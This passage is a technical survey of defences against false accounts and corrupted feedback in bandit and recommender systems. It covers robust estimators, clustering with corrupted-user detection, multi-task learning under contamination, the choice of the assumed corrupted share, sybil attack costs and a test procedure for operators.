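*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) uses no server. Its example is advertising firms that exchange data on which adverts people click, while some of the firms want to spread offensive content. There are no features or contexts. Each participant tells its neighbours in a network how often it has tried each item and the average reward it received. It ignores neighbours who have tried an item much less often than it has, discards the f highest and f lowest of the remaining averages, where f is the largest number of adversarial neighbours any participant may have, and averages the rest with its own. If too few neighbours are left, the participant relies on its own data.

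Zhu and colleagues prove that no honest participant does worse than it would by running a standard algorithm alone. Together, the honest participants do strictly better if everyone has at least 3f+1 neighbours. Hu, Wang and Chen (2025) say in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* that this improvement is only a constant factor and does not grow with the number of participants.

Hu and colleagues propose DeMABAR, an algorithm that divides exploration among neighbours, who exchange data only at the end of each phase. It uses a trimmed mean and needs to know α. It never permanently eliminates an item but gives those that look poor fewer trials. Therefore, if the share of corrupted neighbours exceeds α, regret rises only in proportion to the total corruption, provided that this total is limited.

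For an item that is worse than the best by Δ, DeMABAR's regret bound is of order log²T/((1−2α)vΔ), where v is roughly the number of neighbours. Learning alone gives regret of about log T/Δ. The bound thus implies almost the full benefit of sharing, and Hu and colleagues write that the algorithm can almost completely eliminate the influence of the attacks.

This is hard to reconcile with Mitra and colleagues' lower bound. When the best item leads by only about α/√T, honest participants lose on the order of α√T, however many there are. The argument should also hold for participants who trust their own records, because T rewards are too few to reveal such a small gap. Hu and colleagues' bound would fall below this loss once v exceeds about log²T/α², so it can hold only for smaller neighbourhoods.

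## Honest users with different tastes, and detecting adversarial ones

The guarantees so far assume that all honest users have the same mean rewards. In practice tastes differ, so a policy that is best on average may be poor for some users. Differences between honest users also make fake accounts harder to recognise.

### Small differences

Kwon and colleagues consider honest users whose preferences are similar but not identical. Let V_i(π) be the value of policy π for user i. They assume that for any two honest users i and j, and for every policy,

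|V_i(π) − V_j(π)| ≤ ε₀.

Suppose the system has found a policy within ε of the best for user j. User i's favourite policy is worth at most ε₀ more to i than to j, and the system's policy is worth at most ε₀ less to i than to j, so user i loses at most ε + 2ε₀ per recommendation. Kwon and colleagues state that their complete procedure achieves a loss of order ε + ε₀, because its robust estimators tolerate small shifts in the data. More interactions reduce ε but not ε₀.

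Like ε, ε₀ is an average over contexts, so two users can still differ much more in a single context.

Kwon and colleagues suggest removing the remaining loss by learning in two stages. The system first finds a common policy with the robust procedure, then continues to learn for each user separately. If the second stage uses only the user's own record, it is as safe as learning alone but, without further assumptions, also as slow. The common policy limits the user's loss in the meantime.

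Differences in taste also help attackers. Suppose that in one population every honest user clicks on an item 50% of the time, while in another a tenth of honest users click on it 80% of the time and the rest 50%. The average click rates among honest users are then 50% and 53%. If 10% of all users are adversarial, they can pose as enthusiasts in the first population and click almost exactly like the majority in the second. Either way, the system records 90% of users clicking 50% of the time and 10% clicking 80% of the time. Attackers can hide this gap of 3 percentage points however often users return, whereas the gap they can hide shrinks with repeat visits when all honest users have the same taste.

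### Grouping users with the same taste

If tastes differ widely but fall into a few types, a system can learn one policy per type. It compares users' estimated preferences, groups similar users and pools feedback within each group. Researchers call this clustering of bandits.

Adversarial users can break this approach because their behaviour need not fit any type. Kwon and colleagues point out that the number of groups may then grow in proportion to the number of users, with very uneven group sizes, whereas the clustering methods they cite need a small, constant number of groups. False accounts can also imitate a group's taste until the system pools their feedback with that of the group's honest members.

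*Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) develops a clustering algorithm for a milder kind of attack. Each item has d known features, and each user has d weights that determine their mean reward for every item. The users form m groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. Corrupted users also belong to these groups and behave like the other members most of the time, but they occasionally change a reward. All these changes add up to at most C.

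Their algorithm, RCLUB-WCU, works as follows:

1. Link every user to every other user.
2. When a user arrives, treat everyone connected to them, directly or through other users, as their group.
3. Estimate the group's weights from its members' feedback, counting uncertain feedback less.
4. Show the item with the highest upper confidence bound for this group.
5. Update the user's own estimated weights, and cut the links to users whose estimates are now too far away.

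Like Tani and Futami's algorithm, step 3 gives less weight to feedback where the system has little data. If the uncertainty r about this user's response to the item is above a cut-off κ, the observation gets the weight κ/r instead of 1. For example, a cut-off of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give a weight of 0.2. Wang and colleagues describe feedback with high uncertainty as more likely to be corrupted. However, the weight depends only on the items shown and not on the reward, so a false click gets the same weight as an honest one in the same situation.

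The distance at which step 5 cuts the link between two users shrinks as they supply more feedback, but it includes a fixed allowance for corruption. Without this allowance, a few false rewards could separate a user from their true group, but it also makes groups with similar tastes harder to separate. A group consists of everyone connected through a chain of links, so a single user linked to two groups can keep them joined.

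The total regret over T rounds with u users is at most of order

(C√d/(γ²λ) + 1/λ²) · u · log T + d√(mT) · log T + mCd · log^1.5 T.

Here γ is the smallest distance between the weights of two groups, and λ measures how varied the available items are. The first term comes from finding the groups, the second from learning m sets of weights, and the third from corruption after the groups are correct. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d√(mT) + dC, so the growth with T is nearly optimal.

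The theorem requires that the groups be clearly separated, that users arrive uniformly at random, and that item features be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The operator also needs a bound on C, and Wang and colleagues suggest using √T if C is unknown. Like the other defences that assume a limited C, this one doesn't cover the case where a fixed share of users always lie.

### Flagging users who deviate from their group

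Wang and colleagues add a detector called OCCUD. It estimates each user's weights a second time by ordinary regression, which counts all feedback equally, and compares the result with the robust estimate for the user's group. Both estimates should be close to an honest user's true weights, but if a user has often reported false rewards, the ordinary estimate should be further away. OCCUD flags a user when the distance between the two estimates exceeds what random error and the assumed corruption can explain.

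They prove that, once the groups are correct, a flagged user is corrupted with probability at least 1−5δ, where the operator chooses δ. The theorem sets no minimum for the share of corrupted users that the detector finds, so a detector that never flagged anyone would also satisfy it. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) restates the result in the same one-sided form.

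The guarantee also applies only after enough rounds to find the groups, and Wang and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number. With the 50 features of their experiments and feature vectors of length at most 1, λ cannot exceed 0.02. For δ = 0.01, which makes each flag at least 95% reliable, the formula then gives at least 2.9 million interactions per user. The number actually needed may be far lower, but the experiments had only 500 to 1,000 interactions per user, so the theorem does not cover them.

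Wang and colleagues ran experiments on one synthetic dataset and three based on real ratings from Movielens, Amazon and Yelp. On Amazon, they counted reviewers as corrupted if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". The Yelp data already had labels for corrupted users, and on Movielens they chose which users to corrupt. They turned the ratings into 50 weights per user and simulated one million rounds. Corrupted users reversed the sign of their mean rewards for the first 20,000 rounds and behaved honestly after that.

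RCLUB-WCU had the lowest regret on all four datasets. Algorithms that learned a single set of weights for everyone did worst on the synthetic data, whether or not they were robust to corruption, because they ignored the differences in taste. On Amazon, where the fewest users were corrupted, RCLUB-WCU's advantage was smaller.

Wang and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

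| Dataset | Users | Corrupted | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 |
| Movielens | 1,000 | 10% | 0.650 | 0.850 |
| Amazon | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 |

A simpler detector, which compared only the robust estimates, scored close to 0.5 throughout. OCCUD's results are good given how little feedback was false. On the synthetic data, a corrupted user reversed about 20 rewards and then gave about 980 honest ones.

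But an AUC of 0.84 is not enough to ban accounts automatically. If the suspicion scores of honest and corrupted users follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching half of the 49 corrupted users on Amazon would mean flagging about 108 honest ones, and catching half of the 618 on Yelp would mean flagging about 445. OCCUD's own threshold is meant to flag fewer honest users, but it may also miss more corrupted ones.

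### Sharing between different tasks under attack

A system can also serve different tastes without grouping users, by learning a common model and letting each user deviate from it. *Adaptive and robust multi-task learning* (Duan and Wang, 2023) proposed a family of such methods. In a simple version, each user has their own vector of d parameters, and the method penalises each vector in proportion to its distance from a common centre. Users whose data lie near the centre adopt it, and users further away keep most of their differences from it.

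The penalty also limits the influence of false accounts, but not as much as possible. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) compares the error that false data can cause in Duan and Wang's method with the lower bound for any defence. With n observations per user, the error can be of order α√(d/n), while the known lower bound is α/√n. The two differ by a factor of √d, which is ten for a model with d = 100 parameters.

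Tian and colleagues prove that a better penalty of the same kind would not help. They study users whose data are normally distributed around their parameters, and show that a broad class of penalties around a common centre has a worst-case error of at least order α√(d/n), even if all honest users are identical. Two other families of penalties, which apply to the whole table of users and parameters, can have an error of order √(d/n) even without an attack, which is no better than learning from each user's data alone.

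Detecting outliers has the same weakness. Tian and colleagues consider methods that give each user a suspicion score, discard those with the highest scores and average the rest. As in the attack described earlier for long vectors, adversarial users submit data that is as far from the truth as honest data typically is, here about √(d/n), but all deviate in the same direction, which shifts the average by about α√(d/n). The proof for scoring methods requires at least as many parameters as users, so it does not directly cover a service with 10,000 users and 20 features.

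Their own method removes the factor √d by applying spectral filtering to gradients. A user's gradient describes how to change the current parameters to make them fit that user's data better. The method repeats these steps:

1. Compute every user's gradient at the current common parameters.
2. Filter the gradients along the direction in which they vary most in excess of what random error explains. This version removes extreme users at random instead of reducing their weights.
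3. Average the remaining gradients and adjust the common parameters accordingly.
4. Adjust each user's personal parameters with a mixture of the common gradient and their own, both computed at those personal parameters.

In step 4, the method compares the user's own gradient with the common one. If they differ by less than a threshold of about √(d/n), it uses the common gradient. Otherwise, it uses the user's own gradient, moved towards the common one by that threshold. Small differences, which may be noise, therefore have no effect on the personal parameters.

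Tian and colleagues set the filter's threshold by estimating how much honest data vary, which they can do because each user supplies several observations. They calculate a covariance matrix for each user, keep the matrices that are close to at least a quarter of the others, and average those.

For L users, and apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when n is small compared with d, the error in an honest user's parameters is of order

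min( √(d/(nL)) + α/√n + √α·h + h_k , √(d/n) ).

Here h_k is user k's distance from the common parameters, and h is the typical distance for honest users. The term √α·h reflects how attackers can hide among differing tastes, as in the example with the enthusiasts. Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form.

With 10,000 users, 20 parameters, 100 observations per user and α = 0.1, a user learning alone has an error of about 0.45. If h and h_k are both 0.1, the first expression in the formula gives about 0.15. Most of that comes from the user's difference from the average, and only 0.01 comes from the term α/√n. For a user with h_k = 1, the minimum is 0.45, so someone with very unusual tastes does about as well as they would alone.

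The theorem requires a loss function that curves upwards near the solution, gradients with light tails, starting values close enough to the true parameters and a known bound on α. The upper and lower bounds match if each user has at least about as many observations as there are parameters, and can match with fewer if α or the number of users is small enough. The method therefore suits a recommender with a moderate number of features rather than a table with thousands of entries. It works on data already collected and does not decide which items to show.

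Tian and colleagues tested it on simulated regression problems with 40 tasks, 50 parameters and 50 observations per task. In 20% of the tasks, the parameters had the opposite sign and were three times as large, and the features and noise were also shifted. The table shows the average error in the estimated parameters of the honest tasks.

| Method | Identical tasks | Typical distance 1.2 from the centre | Typical distance 2.8 |
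|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 0.219 | 0.989 | 1.621 |
| Filter with block averages, one answer for all | 0.211 | 1.251 | 2.853 |
| Duan and Wang | 0.389 | 1.197 | 1.897 |
| Median of each entry, one answer for all | 0.414 | 1.443 | 3.212 |
| Each task alone | 1.872 | 1.902 | 2.035 |
| Plain average | 13.061 | 13.118 | 13.353 |

When the tasks differ greatly, a robust common answer is worse than learning alone. The new method was still better than learning alone at the largest distance between tasks, though by less than when the tasks were identical. The attack followed a fixed pattern, so these results don't show how the method would do against the worst possible attack.

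They also used smartphone recordings of 30 volunteers to predict whether a person was sitting. When they corrupted the data of a quarter of the volunteers, the new method's error rate for the others rose from 2.1% to 2.3%. The error rate was 5.9% when learning from each volunteer alone, 14.9% with the plain average and 17.2% with Duan and Wang's method.

*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) addresses a related problem in which the contaminated share is unknown and may be large. It assumes that the honest tasks share an underlying structure but allows their parameters to differ.

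### Honest users who differ in a few respects

Learning a model for each user is much faster if each user differs from the common model in only a few parameters. Xu and Bastani (2021), in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics*, found this pattern in models that predict diabetes at 13 hospitals. Each model used 77 features, and no hospital differed detectably from the common model in more than eight of them. These differences still mattered, since a model trained at one hospital had an AUC of 0.8 there but only 0.5 to 0.65 at the others.

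Their estimator first fits a separate model for each hospital and takes the trimmed mean of each coefficient across hospitals. It then adjusts this common model to each hospital with LASSO, a regression method that penalises deviations so that most of them become exactly zero.

The plain mean would not work in the first step because, if each hospital is unusual in different respects, the averaged model may differ from any one hospital in almost every coefficient. The trimmed mean discards a peculiarity if only a few hospitals have it, so it can fail only for coefficients in which many hospitals deviate. With at most eight deviations at each of 13 hospitals, there are at most 104 in total, so at most 26 of the 77 coefficients can have four or more. The LASSO step can correct the errors that remain.

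For a hospital with much less data than the others, the total error over all d coefficients falls from order d/√n to order s/√n, where s is the number of deviations and n is the number of observations at that hospital. With d = 77 and s = 8, the error falls to about a tenth of its former size, ignoring logarithmic factors. Xu and Bastani built the estimator into a contextual bandit algorithm and proved that the regret improves similarly.

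The estimator uses robust statistics to remove genuine differences between honest hospitals. Its guarantee relies on each hospital differing from the common model in only a few parameters, so it is not a defence against attackers, whose false accounts can deviate in every parameter at once. An operator could instead learn the common model with an estimator that resists attacks and then use LASSO for each user, but Xu and Bastani's theorem does not cover this combination.

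### Removing adversarial users or tolerating them

Wang and colleagues treat identifying corrupted users as a goal of its own, while Kwon and colleagues limit these users' influence without identifying them.

Any defence needs more data as the corrupted share grows, so removing false accounts reduces the data required. In the running example with an accuracy of ε = 0.02, the lower-bound formula gives 250 interactions per user. If the operator could remove 500 of the 1,000 false accounts without removing any honest ones, the figure would fall to about 70. A list of suspicious accounts is also useful outside the recommender, for example to investigate fake reviews.

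Attackers are hard to detect because they can choose behaviour that many honest users share. In the earlier attack with three interactions per user, every adversarial user reports at most one click. Banning everyone with at most one click would remove all 1,000 of them, but also about 4,000 of the 9,000 honest users. Such attackers can move a robust estimate only slightly, so tolerating them does much less harm than this ban would. Detection works better against accounts that behave conspicuously for a long time, but a robust estimator already limits the damage from those.

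Filtering out an honest user by mistake does much less harm than banning them, because a filter removes users from only one calculation. In Tian and colleagues' method, every user returns to the data at the next gradient step, and an honest user who was filtered out still gets personal parameters. OCCUD flags users but leaves the decision about removing them to the operator, since RCLUB-WCU does not use the flags when it makes recommendations. For the policy itself, it is safer to tolerate suspicious users and remove them only when there is evidence beyond their ratings, such as many accounts opened from the same device.

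### Honest minorities

Because honest users with unusual tastes also count towards α, one objection is that a robust estimator silences minorities along with attackers.

A trimmed mean can discard honest users with unusual tastes and change which item is recommended. Suppose nobody is adversarial, but the operator assumes that a fraction α = 0.1 of users is corrupted. All users click on item X 30% of the time. A tenth of users are enthusiasts for item Y and click on it 90% of the time, while everyone else clicks on it 28% of the time. Y is better on average, with a mean click rate of 0.342 against 0.30 for X. With enough interactions per user, however, a trimmed mean that discards 10% of users at each end removes all the enthusiasts and estimates 0.28 for Y, so the system recommends X. Compared with recommending Y, this gives each user in the majority 0.02 more clicks per recommendation on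 average and each enthusiast 0.60 fewer.

No other estimator can avoid this risk while also protecting against a corrupted tenth of users. If the enthusiasts were false accounts promoting Y, the records would be the same, but recommending Y would reduce every honest user's clicks by 0.02.

Trimming is not always the cause, however, because any system that shows everyone the same item will disappoint some users when tastes differ. If only 2% of users were enthusiasts, the plain mean for Y would be 0.292, and pooling would choose X as well.

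Grouping can help such a minority by giving it a policy of its own. False accounts that invent a taste nobody shares would then form their own group and affect only themselves. But they can also imitate the minority's taste and join its group. If honest members make up a share p of all users and all the false accounts join them, the corrupted share within the group is

α/(α+p).

This exceeds one half when p is smaller than α. In the running example, 1,000 false accounts can take over any group with fewer than 1,000 honest members, although they are a tenth of all users. Wang and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by limiting the total amount of false feedback.

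Personal learning has no such weakness and can be quick for the users who need it most. Finding the better of two items that differ by Δ for one user takes about 2/Δ² observations, ignoring constants. For an enthusiast in the example, Δ is 0.6, so it takes about six observations. For a user with a preference of only 0.05, it takes about 800, but that user loses little under the common policy. The system must occasionally show people items that the common policy would not choose, because otherwise it cannot learn that an enthusiast likes Y.

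## Choosing the assumed corrupted share and testing the system

Nearly every defence described so far takes α as an input. α determines how many values a trimmed mean discards, how many blocks the median-of-means needs, and how far an item must trail before the system can safely drop it. The operator has to choose α using information from outside the feedback data. In the attack behind the lower bound, a population with 10% adversarial users produces records that look the same as those of a population with none, so the records alone cannot give a safe upper limit on α.

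### What platforms report about false accounts

α is a share of accounts, and one person can hold many. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Social Media Today notes that many people doubt Meta's figure of about 4% of monthly users, because of the fake profiles they come across themselves.

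The estimate in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also differs from α in whom it counts. It includes personal profiles created for a business or a pet, which may well give honest feedback. It omits genuine users who sell their ratings, although they belong in α.

Counts of removed accounts are much larger and less useful. The number was 4.33 billion in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*. Meta detects many of these accounts within minutes of their creation, before they could have rated anything. From the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, the number it acted against rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion, while the estimated share of fake accounts among active people rose by only one percentage point.

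### Why a platform-wide average can mislead

Even an accurate estimate of the average corrupted share can be far off for a particular item if users choose what to rate. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* that often only 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 5% of them false, and 1% of the honest users rate a certain film, giving it 9,500 honest ratings. If all 50,000 false accounts rate the film too, they supply 84% of its ratings. To supply 10%, an attacker needs about 1,060 accounts, or 0.1% of those on the platform.

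The defences of Kwon and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the system assigns items at random and records every response, including the absence of a click. This spreads the false accounts over all the items. An operator who relies on voluntary star ratings loses this protection and has to estimate α among the accounts that rate each item.

An operator of a large platform can also learn from a random sample of accounts. If 5% of all accounts are false, a sample of 10,000 contains about 500 false ones, give or take a few dozen. An attacker with 1,000 accounts on a platform of 100 million would most likely have none in the sample. This works only if the operator draws the sample, because an attacker can enrol every false account in a programme that users join voluntarily.

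Investigators can also audit the sample, using evidence such as payment histories or shared devices. If they find 15 false accounts among 300 chosen at random, the true share is probably below about 8%, so α = 0.1 leaves some margin. That margin has to cover the false accounts they missed, and nobody can calculate how many there are.

### Setting α too low or too high

Kwon and colleagues ran their complete procedure with the assumed share of adversarial users, α, set to 0.1 while the true share varied from 0 to 0.3. The procedure still did better than the comparison methods when the true share was below 0.1, but it began to lose its robustness above that. They concluded that overestimating the share is always safer than underestimating it.

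The following calculation shows why, using a trimmed mean that discards the top and bottom 10% of users' averages. In this example, honest users click on an item half the time, adversarial users always click on it, and each user has 40 interactions with it.

| True corrupted share | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 55% | 51.7% |
| 15% | 57.5% | 54.8% |
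| 20% | 60% | 57.9% |
| 30% | 65% | 64.1% |

Trimming removes all the false accounts if they make up no more than 10% of the total. Any false accounts beyond that share stay in the average. The error almost triples as the share rises from 10% to 15%, and at 30% the trimmed mean is hardly better than the plain mean.

Setting the assumed corrupted share too high slows learning, because N grows in proportion to α for rewards of bounded variance and roughly to α² for clicks. It also removes more honest users with unusual tastes and biases the estimates of rarely clicked items downwards. If genuine purchases are rare and nobody is attacking, a high setting can do more harm than a low one.

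A small service should use the effective share max(SA/L, α) to plan the number of interactions per user, but a higher effective share is no reason to trim more values. With ten contexts (S), ten items (A) and 500 users (L), SA/L is 0.2 even if every account is honest.

### What it costs to create a false majority or minority

In a sybil attack, one person uses many false identities. According to *Distributed Computing Column 43*, Douceur coined the term in 2002, after a book about a patient with sixteen personalities.

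With H honest accounts, an attacker reaches the share α with

H · α/(1−α)

false ones. For 9,000 honest accounts, that is 1,000 accounts for a share of 10%, 2,250 for 20%, 4,500 for a third and 9,000 for a half. The price of an account therefore largely determines which α is realistic, and an operator can work backwards from what an attack would be worth. If false accounts cost one dollar each and a seller would gain $500 from a better position, 10% is a cautious setting for this system. If the gain is $5,000, it is not.

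Requiring accounts to be active before they count makes an attack take more work. In the running example, each account must complete 400 interactions, so 1,000 false accounts have to produce 400,000. If the operator plans for α = 0.2 instead, honest users need 800 interactions each, twice as many. To exceed the new limit, an attacker needs more than 2,250 accounts with 800 interactions each, or more than 1.8 million interactions in total, about 4.5 times as many as before. A daily limit per account also forces the attacker to keep the accounts active for weeks. But software can produce clicks with little effort, so these requirements mostly help if the operator can recognise automated activity.

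Checks at registration all have weaknesses, and Yu and colleagues go through the common ones:

- Credit cards and passports identify people reliably but deter users who value their privacy.
- Text-message checks fail against attackers with access to cheap phone accounts.
- Attackers can repost image puzzles on their own websites, where visitors solve them to get in.
- Fees discourage the participation that recommenders depend on.
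- Limits per internet address do little against a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Computational puzzles have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues consider requiring each account to solve a one-minute puzzle every week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so one computer can maintain about 10,000 accounts. The 1,000 false accounts in the running example would need only about 17 hours of computing a week, which would deter few attackers.

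A puzzle scheme can at least require less work from honest users than from the attacker. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* describes a scheme in which honest participants together work at a rate on the order of √(TJ) + J, where T is the attacker's rate of work and J is the rate at which honest participants join. For T = 10,000 and J = 100, their rate is about 1,100, while earlier defences required work in proportion to T. The paper also proves that no algorithm in a large family can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

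Some defences use friendships between users, on the theory that it is hard to get real people to befriend false accounts. The number of false accounts they let in is roughly proportional to the number of links between honest and malicious users. Yu and colleagues give an example in which every user has ten friends and the attacker hijacks 0.1% of the honest accounts. The number of links this creates is about 1% of the number of honest users, which lets in enough false accounts to outvote the 1% who vote on a given item. But if a recommender collects feedback from everybody, the same number of false accounts makes α only about 1%. A defence that is too weak for voluntary votes can therefore be adequate for such a recommender, provided the service has a social network.

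### Recommenders that limit each account's influence

Older research on manipulation instead used a particular user's own ratings as trusted data, evaluating other accounts by how well their ratings predict what that user likes.

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied systems that predict a user's ratings from those of other users. In the algorithms they call linear, the prediction is a mixture of what the system would learn from honest accounts and what it would learn from false ones. Each rating the user gives shows which of the two describes this user better, so the weight of the false data shrinks. If a share r of the data is false, the average distortion of the predictions for the first n products a user rates is at most

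(1/n) · ln(1/(1−r)).

This distortion is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the share of correct predictions drops by at most the square root of half its value. With r = 0.1, a system that would otherwise predict 80% of like-or-dislike ratings correctly still gets at least 75% right, on average, over a user's first 21 ratings. With r = 0.5, the formula guarantees the same average over the first 139 ratings.

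The bound holds whatever strategy manipulators use, even if they know all the honest data. It assumes that honest users behave exactly as the algorithm would predict from honest data alone, but no real algorithm predicts that accurately. Yan and Van Roy point out that the bound also does not protect any single product. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total distortion that stays the same however many products the user rates. For r = 0.1, the theorem does not rule out the total distortion falling on one product and shifting its prediction by up to 0.23.

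Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a user's ratings from the users with the most similar histories, have no such guarantee. As a user rates more products, honest neighbours can drop out while false ones remain. When Yan and Van Roy added false ratings to a set of Netflix ratings, a nearest-neighbour method's distortion far exceeded the bound. Distortion stayed below the bound for two other methods, one linear and one that behaves almost linearly with enough data.

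*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) gives every account an influence budget for each target user. When an account's rating changes a prediction, the system waits for the target user to rate the item, then checks whether the change improved or worsened the prediction. The harm an account can do never exceeds the good it has already done plus a small starting allowance of c/n. An attacker with n accounts can therefore cause total damage of at most c, whatever the share of honest users.

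This protection requires the system to ignore much of what genuine newcomers contribute. It loses information of order log(n/c) per honest rater, and Resnick and Sami prove that no equally robust system can avoid such a loss. With c = 1, preparing for a million false accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the loss, from about 7 to 14 units. But the loss grows without limit as n grows, so a useful recommender cannot withstand an unlimited number of false accounts in this model. The scheme also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker may be able to submit ratings that do no harm at first but mislead the algorithm later.

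DSybil, the system of Yu and colleagues, can face an unlimited number of false accounts over time because it limits only how many vote on any one item. It recommends items that are either good or bad, such as news stories or shared files, and keeps a separate trust score for each voter on behalf of each user:

1. Every voter starts with no trust.
2. If some item's voters have enough trust between them, the system recommends that item. Otherwise it picks an item at random.
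3. If a random pick turns out to be good, its new voters share a fixed amount of trust, and the trust of all its voters then doubles.
4. If the recommended item is bad, the trust of its voters is halved.

Voters gain no trust from voting for a good item that already had enough trusted votes, so false accounts can't build up trust by voting for items that everybody likes. Yu and colleagues also explain that a trial period is no substitute, because false accounts would vote for ten good items and then start to cheat.

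The number of bad recommendations a user receives is at most of order D·log M, and no algorithm in this setting can do better. M is the largest number of false accounts voting on any item, and D is the number of like-minded honest users whose votes together cover a substantial share of the good items. On a year of data from the news site Digg, with up to 10 billion false votes per story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of the recommendations were bad. This fell to 4% if the user had used the system for a month before the attack began.

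A later paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, gives a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist. These methods need a lot of feedback from each user, and DSybil cannot handle star ratings. They are most useful when the share of false accounts is unknown or very large.

### When half or more of the accounts are false

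Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 accounts click on item X 60% of the time and on item Y 40% of the time. The other 5,000 do the opposite. Either group could be the honest one, and the records would be the same. Any rule the system uses therefore recommends X with the same probability in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Each wrong recommendation gets 0.2 fewer clicks from honest users, on average, than the right one would.

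The guarantees of Kwon and colleagues stop at α = 1/3 because of the estimators they use. At α = 1/2, no method that relies only on the accounts' feedback can succeed, because the honest and corrupted accounts are symmetric.

Qiao and Valiant mention two ways around this problem, both developed in earlier work on other learning problems. The first is to return a short list of answers instead of one. The honest population makes up at least a share 1−α of the accounts, and there can be only about 1/(1−α) separate groups of that size. The list therefore has two entries for α = 0.5 and ten for α = 0.9. In the example, it would contain one policy that recommends X and one that recommends Y.

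The second way is to use a small amount of verified data. The two ways work well together, because choosing between finished policies takes far less data than learning one. In the running example, learning the whole table from trusted users alone would take about 40,000 interactions. Measuring the value of one policy to within ε = 0.05 takes about 1/ε² = 400, regardless of the number of contexts and items. Ignoring constants, comparing two candidates would take 800 interactions and comparing ten would take 4,000. Forty trusted users with 20 recommendations each could therefore provide enough data in a day to choose between two policies.

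This requires an algorithm that produces the list. Qiao and Valiant thought that variants of their algorithms might do so for batches of data, but they did not develop one.

A trusted panel is also useful when the corrupted share is below one half. If its members click much less often than the system predicts, α was probably too low or some other assumption has failed. The panel has to resemble the other honest users, and attackers must not be able to join it.

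### The simulations of Kwon and colleagues

Kwon and colleagues experimented only on synthetic data. In the main series, they started from ten contexts, ten items, 30 interactions per user and 20% adversarial users, then varied the number of contexts, items or interactions. The number of users was of order SA·log(SA), which is about 460 for the starting values if the constant factor is 1. They averaged each result over 50 runs.

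The experiments compared the robust procedure with two versions of the standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm, one that learned separately for every user and one that pooled all feedback. The robust procedure found better policies than both. Its results did not get worse when only the number of contexts or only the number of items grew, which is consistent with a data requirement that depends on the smaller of the two numbers.

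Kwon and colleagues plot these results as curves, with no table of values. The caption gives the loss as proportional to √(min(S,A) · T/L), which would mean that more interactions per user make the policy worse. According to their theorem, the loss should be proportional to √(min(S,A) · L/T).

The separate learner was unlikely to do well in this test, since 30 interactions cannot cover a table of 100 entries. The pooled learner is the more informative comparison, but the description of the experiments omits how the adversarial users behaved. Since the best item led by about 0.3, the experiments also do not show how the procedure performs near the theoretical limit.

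Another experiment compared the procedure with an algorithm designed for a limited corruption budget. It used two contexts, five items and 500 users with 500 interactions each, and increased the share of adversarial users step by step. A small share misled the budget algorithm, while the robust procedure still performed well. The theory predicts this because, when the number of interactions per user equals the number of users, a budget of order √T covers only about one user who always lies.

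In this experiment, however, sharing was barely necessary. Each user supplied about 50 observations for each of the ten table entries. If the rewards were clicks, the difference between two items' averages would have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, and a user learning alone would usually have found the best item if its average reward was 0.3 higher than the others'.

Kwon and colleagues also added small random changes to each user's mean rewards, and the procedure still found the best common policy. Independent changes largely cancel out when averaged over users, so the test gives little evidence of how the procedure handles a minority whose members all like the same item, which is the harder case for a robust estimator.

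### A test procedure

An operator can test a system by adding false accounts to records known to be honest. The honest records can come from a simulated table or from a trusted panel that saw random items. The operator runs the system on the same honest records with and without the false accounts, and compares the resulting policies by their value to honest users. The runs without false accounts show how much loss comes from ordinary sampling error and from the defence itself.

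The simulated table should include small gaps between items, because almost any method passes when the best item leads by 0.3. With click data, 40 interactions per user and context, and α = 0.1, false accounts can raise one item's trimmed mean by about 0.017 and lower another's by the same amount, so they should be able to reverse gaps of up to about 0.034 when click rates are near one half. If much larger gaps are reversed in large groups, the software probably has a mistake.

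| Attack | What the false accounts do | What to measure | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ratings | give the target the highest possible rating and all rivals the lowest | loss for honest users, overall and in each context | the loss exceeds ε, or keeps growing as the false ratings get larger |
| Imitation | shift honest behaviour towards the target, in steps from slight to extreme | the largest loss over all steps | the loss exceeds ε at any step |
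| False contexts | all claim the same rare context | loss in that context, and its estimated frequency | the loss there exceeds the limit the operator has set for a single context |
| Uneven activity | are all active while many honest users drop out | share of false accounts among those that reach N interactions | the share exceeds the assumed α |
| Late activation | behave honestly until the first policy is fixed, then attack | loss after every later update | the best item disappears for good, or the loss stays above ε after a full learning period |

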